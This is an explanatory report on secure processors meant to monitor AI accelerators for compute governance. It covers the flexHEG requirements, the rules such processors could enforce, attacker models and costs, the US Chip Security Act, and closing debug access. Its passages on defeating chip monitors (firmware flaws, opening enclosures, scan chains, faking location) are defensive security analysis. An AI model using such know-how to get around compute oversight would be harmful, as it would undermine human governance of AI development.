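# Secure processors as trusted monitors for AI compute: requirements for security, real-time clocks and randomness

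## What the secure processor does and where the list of requirements comes from

In proposals for governing AI, a secure processor is a small computer that sits beside an AI accelerator, checks what the accelerator does and blocks anything that agreed rules forbid. An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). During training, accelerators do the multiplications and additions that gradually set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. During inference, they use the finished weights to answer requests. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), and developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of accelerators into one cluster to do it.

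The case for attaching rules to these chips rests on their scarcity. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it across a border, but an accelerator is a physical object. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced accelerators. By the figure it cites, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. The paper acknowledges that many of the mechanisms it discusses would no longer be enough if people learned to train dangerous models on consumer hardware.

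Rival states may have no inspector whom both would let near their AI programmes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG as a technical substitute for such an inspector. A device that checks a rule on the spot can report the conclusion and keep the details private. It can also stop a forbidden computation before it happens, whereas a fine or a sanction comes afterwards.

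In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) prefer to do the checking on a second chip with unambiguous access to the accelerator's communication channels. Using the small processors already inside accelerators would be the simplest plan, but they warn that other parties may be unable to fully trust what an accelerator reports about itself, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and the chips are enormously complicated. A second chip can be smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets.

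The 2024 paper acknowledges that, if the monitor is a second chip, someone who intercepts accelerators in the supply chain before assembly gets them without the monitor. Pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not run without its own secure processor, could close that gap, but this again requires the manufacturer's help. Not everyone thinks the monitor needs its own chip. In his talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (Davidad), who originated the concept, explains that the first design had a separate chip because the team expected to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia processor. In a future accelerator, the secure processor could instead occupy an isolated region of the same chip.

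### Certificates out, rules in

The flexHEG design puts the accelerator, its memory and the secure processor inside one secure enclosure, a casing that shows or reacts to attempts to reach the chips. In the version its designers consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through an interlock, where the secure processor can read it and hold it back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule forbids training any model with more than 10²¹ FLOP. Each secure processor counts the operations its accelerator performs and attaches a signed receipt to every result it passes on. Three accelerators send partial results to a fourth, with receipts for 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of separate work. The fourth accelerator's secure processor adds these up to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and allows the work to continue because the total is under the limit. If the next step would take the total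 over 10²¹, it refuses to pass the data on. At the end, it can sign a certificate showing an outside auditor that the model took fewer than 10²¹ FLOP to train, without revealing the model's architecture or data.

Rules are sent in the opposite direction, as code that the secure processor installs only if enough of a named group of parties have signed it. To stop an owner from ignoring new rules, the authorities can make the accelerator depend on a licence, a signed, limited permission without which it stops or slows down. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that devices might have to take an update every three months. Davidad would like rules to be updatable about every ten minutes, so that governments could use the mechanism in an emergency. Neither version needs a two-way internet connection, because an operator can carry a signed file into an isolated data centre or receive it over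 a link that physically allows data in but not out.

The device has to satisfy two parties who may distrust each other. In Davidad's formulation, the governing authority must be able to trust that the limits will hold whatever the owner tries, even with covert help from a foreign government. The owner must be able to trust that the device will never leak data or alter the owner's work, whatever firmware is installed later. Many of the requirements below make sense only as a way to satisfy both parties, because an owner would see a chip that satisfied only the authority as a spying device.

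### Keys, signatures and a trustworthy start

A few standard techniques carry this whole arrangement.

Firmware is the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts, such as the code that tells a network card how to send a packet. The secure processor's firmware includes the rules, so anyone who can freely change the firmware can change the rules.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line message or a terabyte of model weights, and changing a single character of the input produces an unrelated hash. An auditor who records the hash of a training dataset can therefore check later that the developer has handed over the same dataset.

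Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message. Two accelerators that share such a key can exchange weights at high speed, and someone tapping the cable between them can't read the weights. But both accelerators need the key beforehand. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) combines the two methods. Each secure processor picks a random symmetric key, sends it to its approved neighbours encrypted with their public keys, and then uses the faster symmetric encryption for most of the traffic.

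Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The signer computes a signature from the message's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a regulator signs a rule with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and someone changes the exponent to 27 in transit, the check fails.

Secure boot checks signatures when the chip is switched on. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on a small loader program, the loader checks the main firmware, and each stage runs only if its signature is valid. If an attacker substitutes their own loader, the chip will not start. However, the signature on an old version of the firmware remains valid. If version 8 fixed a flaw in version 7, an owner could reinstall version 7 and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in secure memory and refusing any firmware with a lower version.

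The permanent boot code in this example is a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on without checking it. The device's private key is also part of the root of trust because attestation depends on it. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the code it is running. For example, an auditor might send the secure processor a nonce, a number used only once, and receive a signature covering the nonce, the device's identity and the hash of its firmware. The nonce proves that the response is fresh, and the auditor can compare the hash with that of the published firmware. But anyone who copies the private key out of the device can forge attestations that pass these checks for a machine running any code.

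### The 2024 list and its revision

The list of requirements for the secure processor comes from the interim report that Petrie and colleagues published in August 2024. The list is short and contains no figures. The technical report of April 2025 renamed the component the Guarantee Processor and set out the requirements twice more, once as a set of ideal properties and once as a feature list for a project to design the chip. The right-hand column below merges these two later versions.

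| Requirement | Interim report, August 2024 | Technical report, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from flaws | No exploitable flaws or debugging logic | Security against attacks on flaws in the implementation |
| Firmware | Verification and rollback protection | Secure boot with rollback protection; updates only with the required parties' approval |
| Inputs | The inputs needed to monitor the accelerator's use | Robust access to measurements of the accelerator |
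| Speed | Enough to keep up with the accelerator's use | Ideally enough to recheck one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip |
| Time | Real-time clock | Reliable real-time clock |
| Randomness | Random number generator | Secure random number generator |
| Cryptography | Side-channel-resistant hardware | The same aim, with signatures that ideally resist quantum computers |
| Outside audit | In the discussion, outside the list | Auditability by parties who may distrust the designer or manufacturer |
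| Physical attack on the chip | In the discussion of the enclosure | Resistance to attacks that get through the enclosure, including glitches |
| Duplicate execution | An option in the discussion | Ability to run processors in lockstep |
| Storage | Outside the list | Room for months of logs, plus secure non-volatile memory |

Several of the 2024 items follow from this arrangement. A licence that expires on a certain date needs a real-time clock, which keeps the date and time even when the main power is off. Symmetric keys that an eavesdropper must not guess need a source of randomness. The cryptography must also resist side channels, because the accelerator's owner may be the one trying to extract the key. Side channels leak information through timing, power use or radiation.

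The reasons for the requirements added in 2025 are less obvious. Quantum-resistant signatures are included because a future quantum computer could forge the signatures that today's devices accept, and whoever had one could then write their own rules for every device in the field. Davidad also recommends them, arguing that they may be needed within the hardware's working life. Glitch protection guards against brief disturbances, for example of the supply voltage, that can make a chip accept a bad signature. With this requirement, the enclosure is no longer the only protection against an owner who tries to get around the rules. Lockstep means running the same instructions on more than one processor and comparing the outputs, which exposes a fault or a hidden modification in one of them.

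Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power and resists alteration. A device that stores months of logs needs a lot of ordinary memory, which an owner might tamper with or replace. A small secure memory can hold a hash of those logs, and if the logs are changed, they will no longer match the hash.

The most consequential change is that auditability is now a requirement. In 2024 the researchers had already suggested publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Requiring auditability rules out much existing hardware. The Intel Management Engine, a small processor inside many Intel chips, does a related job, but its design is closed and obfuscated, as the flexHEG researchers note.

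A specification should draw on both lists, because the later one does not fully replace the earlier. Petrie and Aarne no longer mention debugging logic by name. Their feature list for the design project also omits the clock, though they require one elsewhere in the same report. These omissions look accidental, but a device built from the feature list alone could not tell when a licence had expired.

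The two reports also differ in what they expect of the device. Dalrymple originally envisioned a chip that had no software bugs and could not be tampered with. It would apply the rules entirely by itself, so no authority would need to know where it was. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues had come to think this infeasible, at least for early versions, because malicious intent is not a technical property that a chip can observe and nobody could justify trusting a technology so completely before it had been widely used. They therefore expect occasional physical inspections and give as much attention to producing evidence for others as to blocking computations. The new entries for logs and audit fit this change in emphasis.

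### Doing it with software or firmware instead

A separate processor takes years to design and install, and two quicker routes use hardware that already exists.

One is software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature of many processors that shields a running program from the rest of the machine and can attest to which program is running. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' programs without being able to read the customers' data. Petrie and Aarne describe how firms such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are adapting the idea to AI training. In EQTY Lab's scheme, keys built into the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

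This could work soon and without new chips, but it has two weaknesses. O'Gara and colleagues note that designers of current TEEs did not aim to protect against an untrusted operator who has physical access to the machine and faces no inspections. In the governance case, that operator is the person under suspicion. Many TEEs also share resources such as cache memory with the rest of the chip, and attackers have used that sharing to extract secrets. Stronger hardware could fix both weaknesses.

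The second weakness would remain after the repair. A TEE can show that a developer ran a certain program, but it does not stop the developer from running a different program with no checks in it. Petrie and Aarne think this evidence may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a serious effort to break the mechanism.

The other route is new firmware for the processors already inside accelerators. This would allow enforcement, because the firmware could periodically require a new licence and stop the accelerator without one. Signals within a chip are also harder to intercept than signals between chips. However, this route depends on the manufacturer. Secure boot allows only firmware signed by the manufacturer to run, so an outside group cannot supply its own. Auditors would also have to judge code running on a proprietary chip whose workings they cannot see,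 which is the problem that led to the idea of a separate processor. Older chips may also lack the circuitry to protect against glitches, which a firmware update cannot add.

Regulators could combine the two options by issuing the next firmware licence only if the TEE records for the previous period were satisfactory. The TEEs would then provide the evidence and the licences the enforcement. Petrie and Aarne also see TEEs as a good place to develop the checking programs that would later move to a secure processor. In an agreement between states that distrust each other, however, both options leave the parties relying on a closed chip from one country's manufacturer, which the other side seems unlikely to accept for long.

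Even a separate processor that works faultlessly can give a worthless answer if someone has corrupted its inputs. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about secure cryptoprocessors, the most similar existing devices. The monitor can better guard against corrupted inputs if it can read more of the accelerator's state, but wider access also gives an attacker more to target and puts more of the owner's secrets at risk.

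### What people have built

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, set the ambitious goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. The interim report of the same month described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts with open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. Its makers wanted something that other researchers could improve on, and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

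In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside. Power draw is difficult to fake without physical changes, but measuring it addresses only one item on the list of requirements, the inputs. The secure processor itself was still a proposal. They estimated that it would take 2 to 4 person-years to find out whether existing network cards could do the job, and 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source block of circuitry that manufacturers could build into their own chips. The 2024 report had described an easier task, in which an off-the-shelf design could serve. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne still thought that existing designs could satisfy at least a minimal version of the requirements; their larger estimate is for a new block with the full feature list. Petrie and colleagues name two open-source designs for roots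 of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible foundations.

The work has since attracted modest funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of about $4.1 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Amodo Design was to receive $1,229,000, two projects at Earendil a total of $1,342,000, TamperSec $461,000, and university groups about $1 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system for leading accelerators would cost $10 million to $100 million, so the round came to less than half of their lowest figure. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* announced a further $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them, across a wider range of mechanisms than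 flexHEG. TamperSec is working on the enclosure, and a recruiting notice by Jonathan H sought engineers to design and prototype it.

These grants gave teams money to build with, and some teams may have got further than they have publicly described. But neither the proposals nor the funding announcements describe a complete secure processor or an outside evaluation of one. A buyer or regulator offered such a device in late 2026 should ask to see the hardware and the test results, rather than rely on the programme having been funded.

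## Choosing the rules to enforce and the attackers to withstand

The specification for a secure processor should start with the rule it will enforce, because different rules need very different hardware. A processor that only has to stop an accelerator when a licence expires can be slow and needs no information about the accelerator's work, whereas one that has to add up all the computation in a training run must read the accelerator's traffic at full speed. Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design goals for a complete flexHEG system but note that a system meeting only some of them can still be useful in narrower settings.

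Every design, whatever rule it enforces, needs secure boot and rollback protection for its firmware. It also needs closed debugging access so that an owner can't take control through a debugging port. The other requirements depend on the rule.

### Five rules and what they need

Suppose a regulator wants developers to report how much they used each accelerator in the past quarter, and wants to check the reports. The secure processor needs trustworthy measurements of the accelerator, a private key to sign its log, and a small protected memory for the log's hash. It does not need the power to stop anything. Its clock can be crude, because an auditor who collects the log on 1 January and again on 1 April knows that the new entries date from that quarter. The processor can also be fairly slow, because it can store hashes of samples and leave the checking for later. The main difficulty is that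 a gap in the log could mean either that the accelerator was off or that someone ran it with the monitor disconnected. An auditor would need other evidence, such as electricity records, to find out which.

A cap on total training computation, like the limit of 10²¹ FLOP in the earlier example, is much more demanding. The processor must be able to hold data back, and it must keep up with the traffic or it will slow the training down. The running total needs protection too. If an owner could restore the memory's contents from the previous day, the count would drop to that day's figure, letting the owner exceed the cap. The secure processors also need fresh random numbers for their keys and nonces. Otherwise an owner might replace a current receipt for 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP with an old one for 2 × 10²⁰. This rule needs no clock, since 10²¹ operations reach the limit whether they take a week or a year.

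Enforcing an expiring licence requires a clock, unless the licence counts hours of use instead of calendar time. Shorter licences need more accurate clocks. A clock that drifts by a minute a day is wrong by an hour and a half after three months, which hardly matters for a quarterly licence but would make a ten-minute one useless. The processor must also be able to stop the accelerator and store enough information to reject a licence that has already expired. It does not need to measure workloads, and it can be much slower. Secrecy also matters less. The processor checks licences with the authority's public key, so an owner who reads everything in its memory still cannot forge one. But the processor must prevent the owner from changing that key, because an owner who could change it could forge any number of licences.

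A limit on cluster size prevents an owner from using all of its accelerators on one model. The owner of 10,000 accelerators, for example, might have to run them in separate groups of at most 1,000. Each secure processor would encrypt all the traffic on its accelerator's fast connections and share keys only with members of its own group. This requires control of every fast connection, enough speed to encrypt the traffic, good randomness for the keys, and device identities that nobody can copy. If two accelerators could share each identity, a group of 1,000 could contain 2,000. The processor does not need to interpret the data or track the date. The rule must also limit how much data may pass between groups over slower connections, or an owner could use those connections to join the groups together again.

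Proof of location usually relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the device a nonce, which the device signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the device is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows, so only a quick reply is evidence of where the device is. The server supplies both the clock and the nonce. The device has to sign quickly, because every millisecond of signing time adds 100 kilometres to the radius. Most importantly, it must keep its private key secret and stay attached to its accelerator. If the key were copied, or the secure processor were separated from the accelerator, the accelerator could seem to be in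 one country while it ran in another.

| Requirement | Reporting past use | Capping training computation | Expiring licence | Limiting cluster size | Proving location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot, firmware rollback protection, closed debugging | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Secret device key, safe from side channels | Essential | Essential | Less important; identity and the authority's public key must be unalterable | Essential | Essential |
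| Measurements of the accelerator's work | Essential | Essential | Unnecessary | Connections only | Unnecessary |
| Ability to block or stop | Unnecessary | Essential | Essential | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Clock | Crude | Unnecessary | Essential, unless the licence counts use | Unnecessary | At the server |
| Fresh randomness | Little | Essential | Only if the device issues nonces | Essential | Little |
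| Stored data safe from rollback | Essential, for the log's hash | Essential, for the total | Essential, for the latest time or licence | Less important; groups can form afresh at each start | Unnecessary |
| Speed | Low | High | Low | High | Low, but with a prompt reply |

Designers can safely make these savings only if they are sure the rule will not change. A firmware update can turn a reporting device into a licensing device, but it cannot add a missing clock or widen a data path. Designers who want to leave the choice of rules open, as the flexHEG designers do, have to build for the most demanding rule they can foresee.

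The long life of the hardware is also a reason to plan for more than the first rule. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG circuitry would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the circuitry. By then, today's rule may well be out of date. A cheap part such as a clock therefore seems worth including even if the first rule doesn't need it. Full-speed access to the accelerator's data is harder to justify because it costs far more.

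### Remote, covert and overt attackers

The second half of a specification describes who will try to break the device. A remote attacker might be a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or someone acting for the owner. They work over a network, so a secure enclosure does nothing to stop them. Petrie and Aarne want the device to be fully secure against non-invasive attacks, because these can spread to many devices, but ask only for resistance to attacks that physically break into it.

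A remote intruder may also be working against the owner, and might take over any mechanism that can stop an accelerator. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that if one bloc of countries designed the secure processor for another, deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism could let the designing bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

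A covert attacker has the hardware in their own building and wants to break the rule without anyone finding out. Examples are a company that would lose its permit if caught and a state that would face retaliation from its treaty partners. Tamper evidence can be enough against such an attacker, because the enclosure does not have to keep them out if opening it leaves marks that an inspector will recognise.

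Random sampling reduces the number of devices an inspector must examine. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 devices and the inspector examines 50 chosen at random, the chance of missing all the tampering is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, because each device examined has a 90% chance of being untouched. If the owner has tampered with only 100 devices, that chance rises to about 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and the inspector would have to examine about 300 devices for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every opened enclosure and the owner cannot predict or influence the choice of devices.

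Tamper evidence also works only if the inspector can find the devices. Aarne and Petrie list three ways of compromising them: corrupting the manufacturing process, diverting devices into a secret data centre, and secretly tampering with them in a known one. Broken seals don't deter tampering in a secret data centre, so tamper evidence depends on records of where the chips are. A device corrupted at the factory may also have an intact seal. Aarne and Petrie therefore want oversight of production and tracking of the chip supply chain, as well as protections on the device. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations, as those agencies do for nuclear weapons.

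An overt attacker does not care about detection. A state might leave a treaty, send the inspectors home and immediately start opening enclosures. A seal that reveals tampering would then add no new information. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a promise about future use is credible only if the device permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rule or extract the secret keys. Erasing the keys alone would not be enough if the accelerator could run without its secure processor, because the state would still have a working chip.

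Self-disabling hardware carries risks, which is a good reason not to require it for a rule that needs only reporting. If one device in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, the owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose ten a year. An outsider who could trigger the mechanism deliberately might destroy all the accelerators in a data centre. Petrie and Aarne include a low false-alarm rate among their design goals, but a buyer would want a measured rate.

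A specification should also account for an owner who cheats secretly at first and openly later. A state could practise on a few diverted devices for years while following the rules everywhere else, then break them openly with a method that already works. Inspections might never detect the practice, but they would still limit how many devices the state could compromise in advance. Protection would then depend on the time and money needed to compromise the rest.

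### The cost of breaking ten thousand devices

For most of the rules above, an attacker gains very little by breaking one chip, which is what security researchers usually report. Aarne and Petrie point out that getting around norms on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, and they expect small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models. The important figure is therefore the cost per device for an attacker who needs to compromise thousands.

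The following comparison uses invented numbers. In one attack, specialists spend $20 million finding a firmware flaw and can then exploit it on any number of devices for $10 each. In the other, a laboratory spends $200,000 on equipment and then $5,000 on skilled work for each device it opens.

| | Firmware flaw | Opening each device |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the first device | $20,000,000 | $200,000 |
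| Cost of each device | $10 | $5,000 |
| Total for 1 device | $20,000,010 | $205,000 |
| Total for 10,000 devices | $20,100,000 | $50,200,000 |
| Average over 10,000 devices | $2,010 | $5,020 |

Someone testing a single device would conclude that the firmware was almost a hundred times harder to attack than the enclosure. But across 10,000 devices, attacking the firmware costs less than half as much as attacking the enclosures. The total costs are equal at about 4,000 devices.

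Comparing only what the attacker spends also understates the difference between attacking the firmware and opening each device. The firmware attack might take an afternoon and damage no hardware. If opening a device takes 20 hours of skilled work, 10,000 devices take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people, and an operation of that size is hard to hide. If one attempt in ten ruins an accelerator worth $30,000, the attacker loses another $30 million.

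The defender's budget is small by comparison. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate an increase of 1–2% in data-centre costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. For a $30,000 accelerator alone, that would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. It makes sense to spend this money first on preventing attacks that work on every device at once. If an unmonitored accelerator costs $50,000 on the black market, nobody has a commercial reason to spend more than that on removing the monitoring from another, so protection against more expensive attacks adds little until the black market shrinks.

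A single broken device does matter in two cases. The first is when many devices share a secret. If they all held the same signing key, an attacker who extracted it from one could forge attestations for the rest without the expense of attacking each one. Each device therefore needs its own key. The second is when devices handle confidential model weights, because a compromised processor could leak any weights that pass through it, and a thief needs only one copy.

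For each known type of attack, a useful specification would state the cost of the first successful attempt, the cost of attacking each further device, the time needed per device and the share of accelerators that the attack destroys. The term "tamper-resistant" on a data sheet gives none of this information.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US lawmakers are considering a much more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling, covers only one of the five rules above, the one on location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott,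 who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it on 3 December.

A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week.

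The bill's central term is "chip security mechanism". An early version, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined this simply as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, adds a list of examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
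- periodic attestations by a reliable company, in the sense of formal statements that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that the Commerce Department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The June text does not require a separate secure processor. If the department accepted site audits, exporters could comply without changing the chips. The text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker, since it only states that it does not order such features. The text does not cover chips inside the United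 States or chips that are not meant for data centres, so it could not support a general limit on AI training.

The final wording may differ, so anyone who has to comply should work from the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In early December, Faisal summarized the measure as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the choice of methods survived the negotiations.

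Under the June text, the department would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, so if the law were signed in December 2026, the requirement would take effect by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could follow after a further assessment. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates from similar deadlines in the March version that these might be about four years away. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first. The odds in the sampling calculation above likewise hold only if the owner can't prepare for the visit.

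The June text is looser than the March version. It applies the requirement only as far as the department's own recommendations support it, rather than "to the maximum extent practicable". It also makes a duty to report missing or tampered chips an optional part of the final rule instead of a compulsory one. That duty is the most relevant provision in the bill for a secure processor's designer, because it would give exporters a reason to buy hardware that detects tampering.

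Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the magazine's report. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

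Foster's account is second-hand and comes from an interested party, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. Nvidia sells software, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in. Faisal reports that Nvidia will now require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use it.

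Foster seems to be right that an accelerator can report where it is. The association has a stronger case when it calls this "untested", at least where the owner is hostile. Unlike a smuggler, Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system, and neither its practice nor a working prototype shows how much it would cost to fake the location of 10,000 chips. The June text would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating such protections at scale, but the estimate would not be due until two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms.

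## Closing debugging access and removing exploitable flaws

Engineers build debugging and test logic into almost every chip because they have no other good way to see inside it. The usual entry point is a JTAG port, named after the Joint Test Action Group, the industry body behind the standard. It lets an engineer pause the processor, read and change its memory, and run a program one instruction at a time. Factories also use scan chains, which temporarily link a chip's storage cells into long lines. A tester shifts in a known pattern, runs the circuit for one clock tick and shifts out the result to check that every part works. Other test modes give direct access to the chip's permanent memory. When a customer returns a faulty chip, the manufacturer needs all this access again to diagnose the fault.

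If debugging and test logic stays usable after the chip leaves the factory, an attacker can use it to bypass every other protection. A scan chain that can shift out test results can also shift out a private key. Someone who can pause the processor can make it skip a signature check, or reset a training run's recorded total from 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to zero. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, which documents an open-source root of trust, adds that a tester could shift in values to imitate a different operating mode. None of these attacks requires a programming mistake, because they use the logic as it was designed to work.

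### From blank silicon to scrap

A manufacturer needs full access to a chip in the factory and has to remove that access before an owner gets the chip. The standard solution is a series of life-cycle states, which the chip records in one-time programmable memory. The bits in this memory change in only one direction, so once the chip has recorded a new state, it cannot return to an earlier one. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* lists the access each state allows.

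| State | Stage of the chip's life | Runs code | Processor debugging | Factory test logic | Direct memory access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank | No | No | No | No |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Under test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in the last test state |
| TEST_LOCKED | In transit during manufacture | No | No | No | No |
| DEV | Software development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PROD | In use | Yes | No | No | No |
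| PROD_END | In use, with no route to RMA | Yes | No | No | No |
| RMA | Back with the manufacturer for fault analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SCRAP | Dead | No | No | No | No |

A blank chip does nothing until a tester supplies a secret token, like a password. Every chip of the same design shares this first token, so anyone who stole it could unlock any blank chip of that design, but those chips hold no secrets. During testing, the hardware prevents anyone from storing the root secrets behind the chip's identity. The manufacturer can write these secrets only after a further token has moved the chip to the DEV, PROD or PROD_END state, where the factory test logic no longer works.

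To move a chip from PROD to RMA ("return material authorization"), the manufacturer needs a token unique to that chip. Before the change, the hardware erases the owner's code and data and confirms the erasure worked. The chip also mixes its current state into every key it derives. A returned chip therefore derives different keys from the ones it used in production, so the manufacturer cannot use it to impersonate the owner or decrypt the owner's old data. Nobody can put the chip back into production afterwards.

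An auditor should still ask whether the open test logic in RMA can reach the root key itself. Mixing in the state stops the chip from recreating its old keys, but someone who had copied the root key might still be able to recreate them on another computer.

Tokens are 128 bits long and the chip allows 24 state changes and attempts in its lifetime, so the chance of guessing a token is at most about 7 × 10⁻³⁸. The chip counts each attempt before checking the token, so an attacker cannot gain extra guesses by interrupting the check. If damage or an attack leaves the recorded state matching none of the valid ones, the chip shuts everything off.

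Published designs differ on who may scrap a chip. OpenTitan allows it without a token or the owner's consent. *Platform Security Requirements* (2024), which sets out the processor designer Arm's minimum requirements, calls for authorisation because an attacker could otherwise erase important secrets. Caliptra, another open-source root of trust, requires a signal on a physical pin. OpenTitan's rule seems too loose for a secure processor, because an intruder who could send the scrap command remotely might disable every accelerator that depends on such a processor.

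### Unlocking a chip that is already in use

OpenTitan does not allow temporary debugging in production. Its designers reason that a safe version would need to limit time and restarts and prevent anyone from replaying an old permission. Even then, an outsider with debugging access could take over the processor without its software detecting it.

Caliptra does allow it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes the procedure:

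1. Someone sets a physical pin before the chip starts, so software alone cannot begin the process.
2. The hardware erases the chip's secrets, including the unique device secret behind its identity, before it opens any debugging port.
3. The engineer's equipment requests one of up to eight levels of access. The chip replies with its identifier and a random 48-byte nonce.
4. The equipment returns both with two signatures, one from a conventional algorithm and one from an algorithm that should resist quantum computers, along with the matching public keys.
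5. The chip hashes the public keys and compares the result with a value that the manufacturer stored in its fuses for that level. If the hashes match and both signatures are valid, it approves the request.

The identifier limits each permission to one chip, and the nonce limits it to one occasion. A forger would have to break both signature algorithms.

The company that builds Caliptra into a larger chip chooses what most of the access levels unlock. In production debug mode, it can also use override registers to turn on test functions elsewhere in the chip that Caliptra has not enabled. An audit of the open-source design would miss part of this access, so auditors also need to examine the finished chip.

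It is unclear whether the PROD_END state closes debugging access permanently. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists no processor debugging in that state, which suggests that it does. But the hardware specification describes the unlocking procedure as available in both PROD and PROD_END, and says only that a PROD_END chip can never move to RMA. A buyer who wants permanent closure should have someone try the unlocking procedure on a finished chip.

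### Permanent closure or an unlock key

Arm notes that manufacturers commonly disable hardware debugging permanently on the devices they sell. This leaves no unlock key to steal, but it makes faults much harder to diagnose. If 1% of 10,000 secure processors failed each year, the manufacturer would have 100 dead devices a year and little means of finding out why they failed. Diagnosis matters more for these processors than for most products, because an owner may claim that the processor wrongly blocked a lawful training run, and the authority may suspect tampering.

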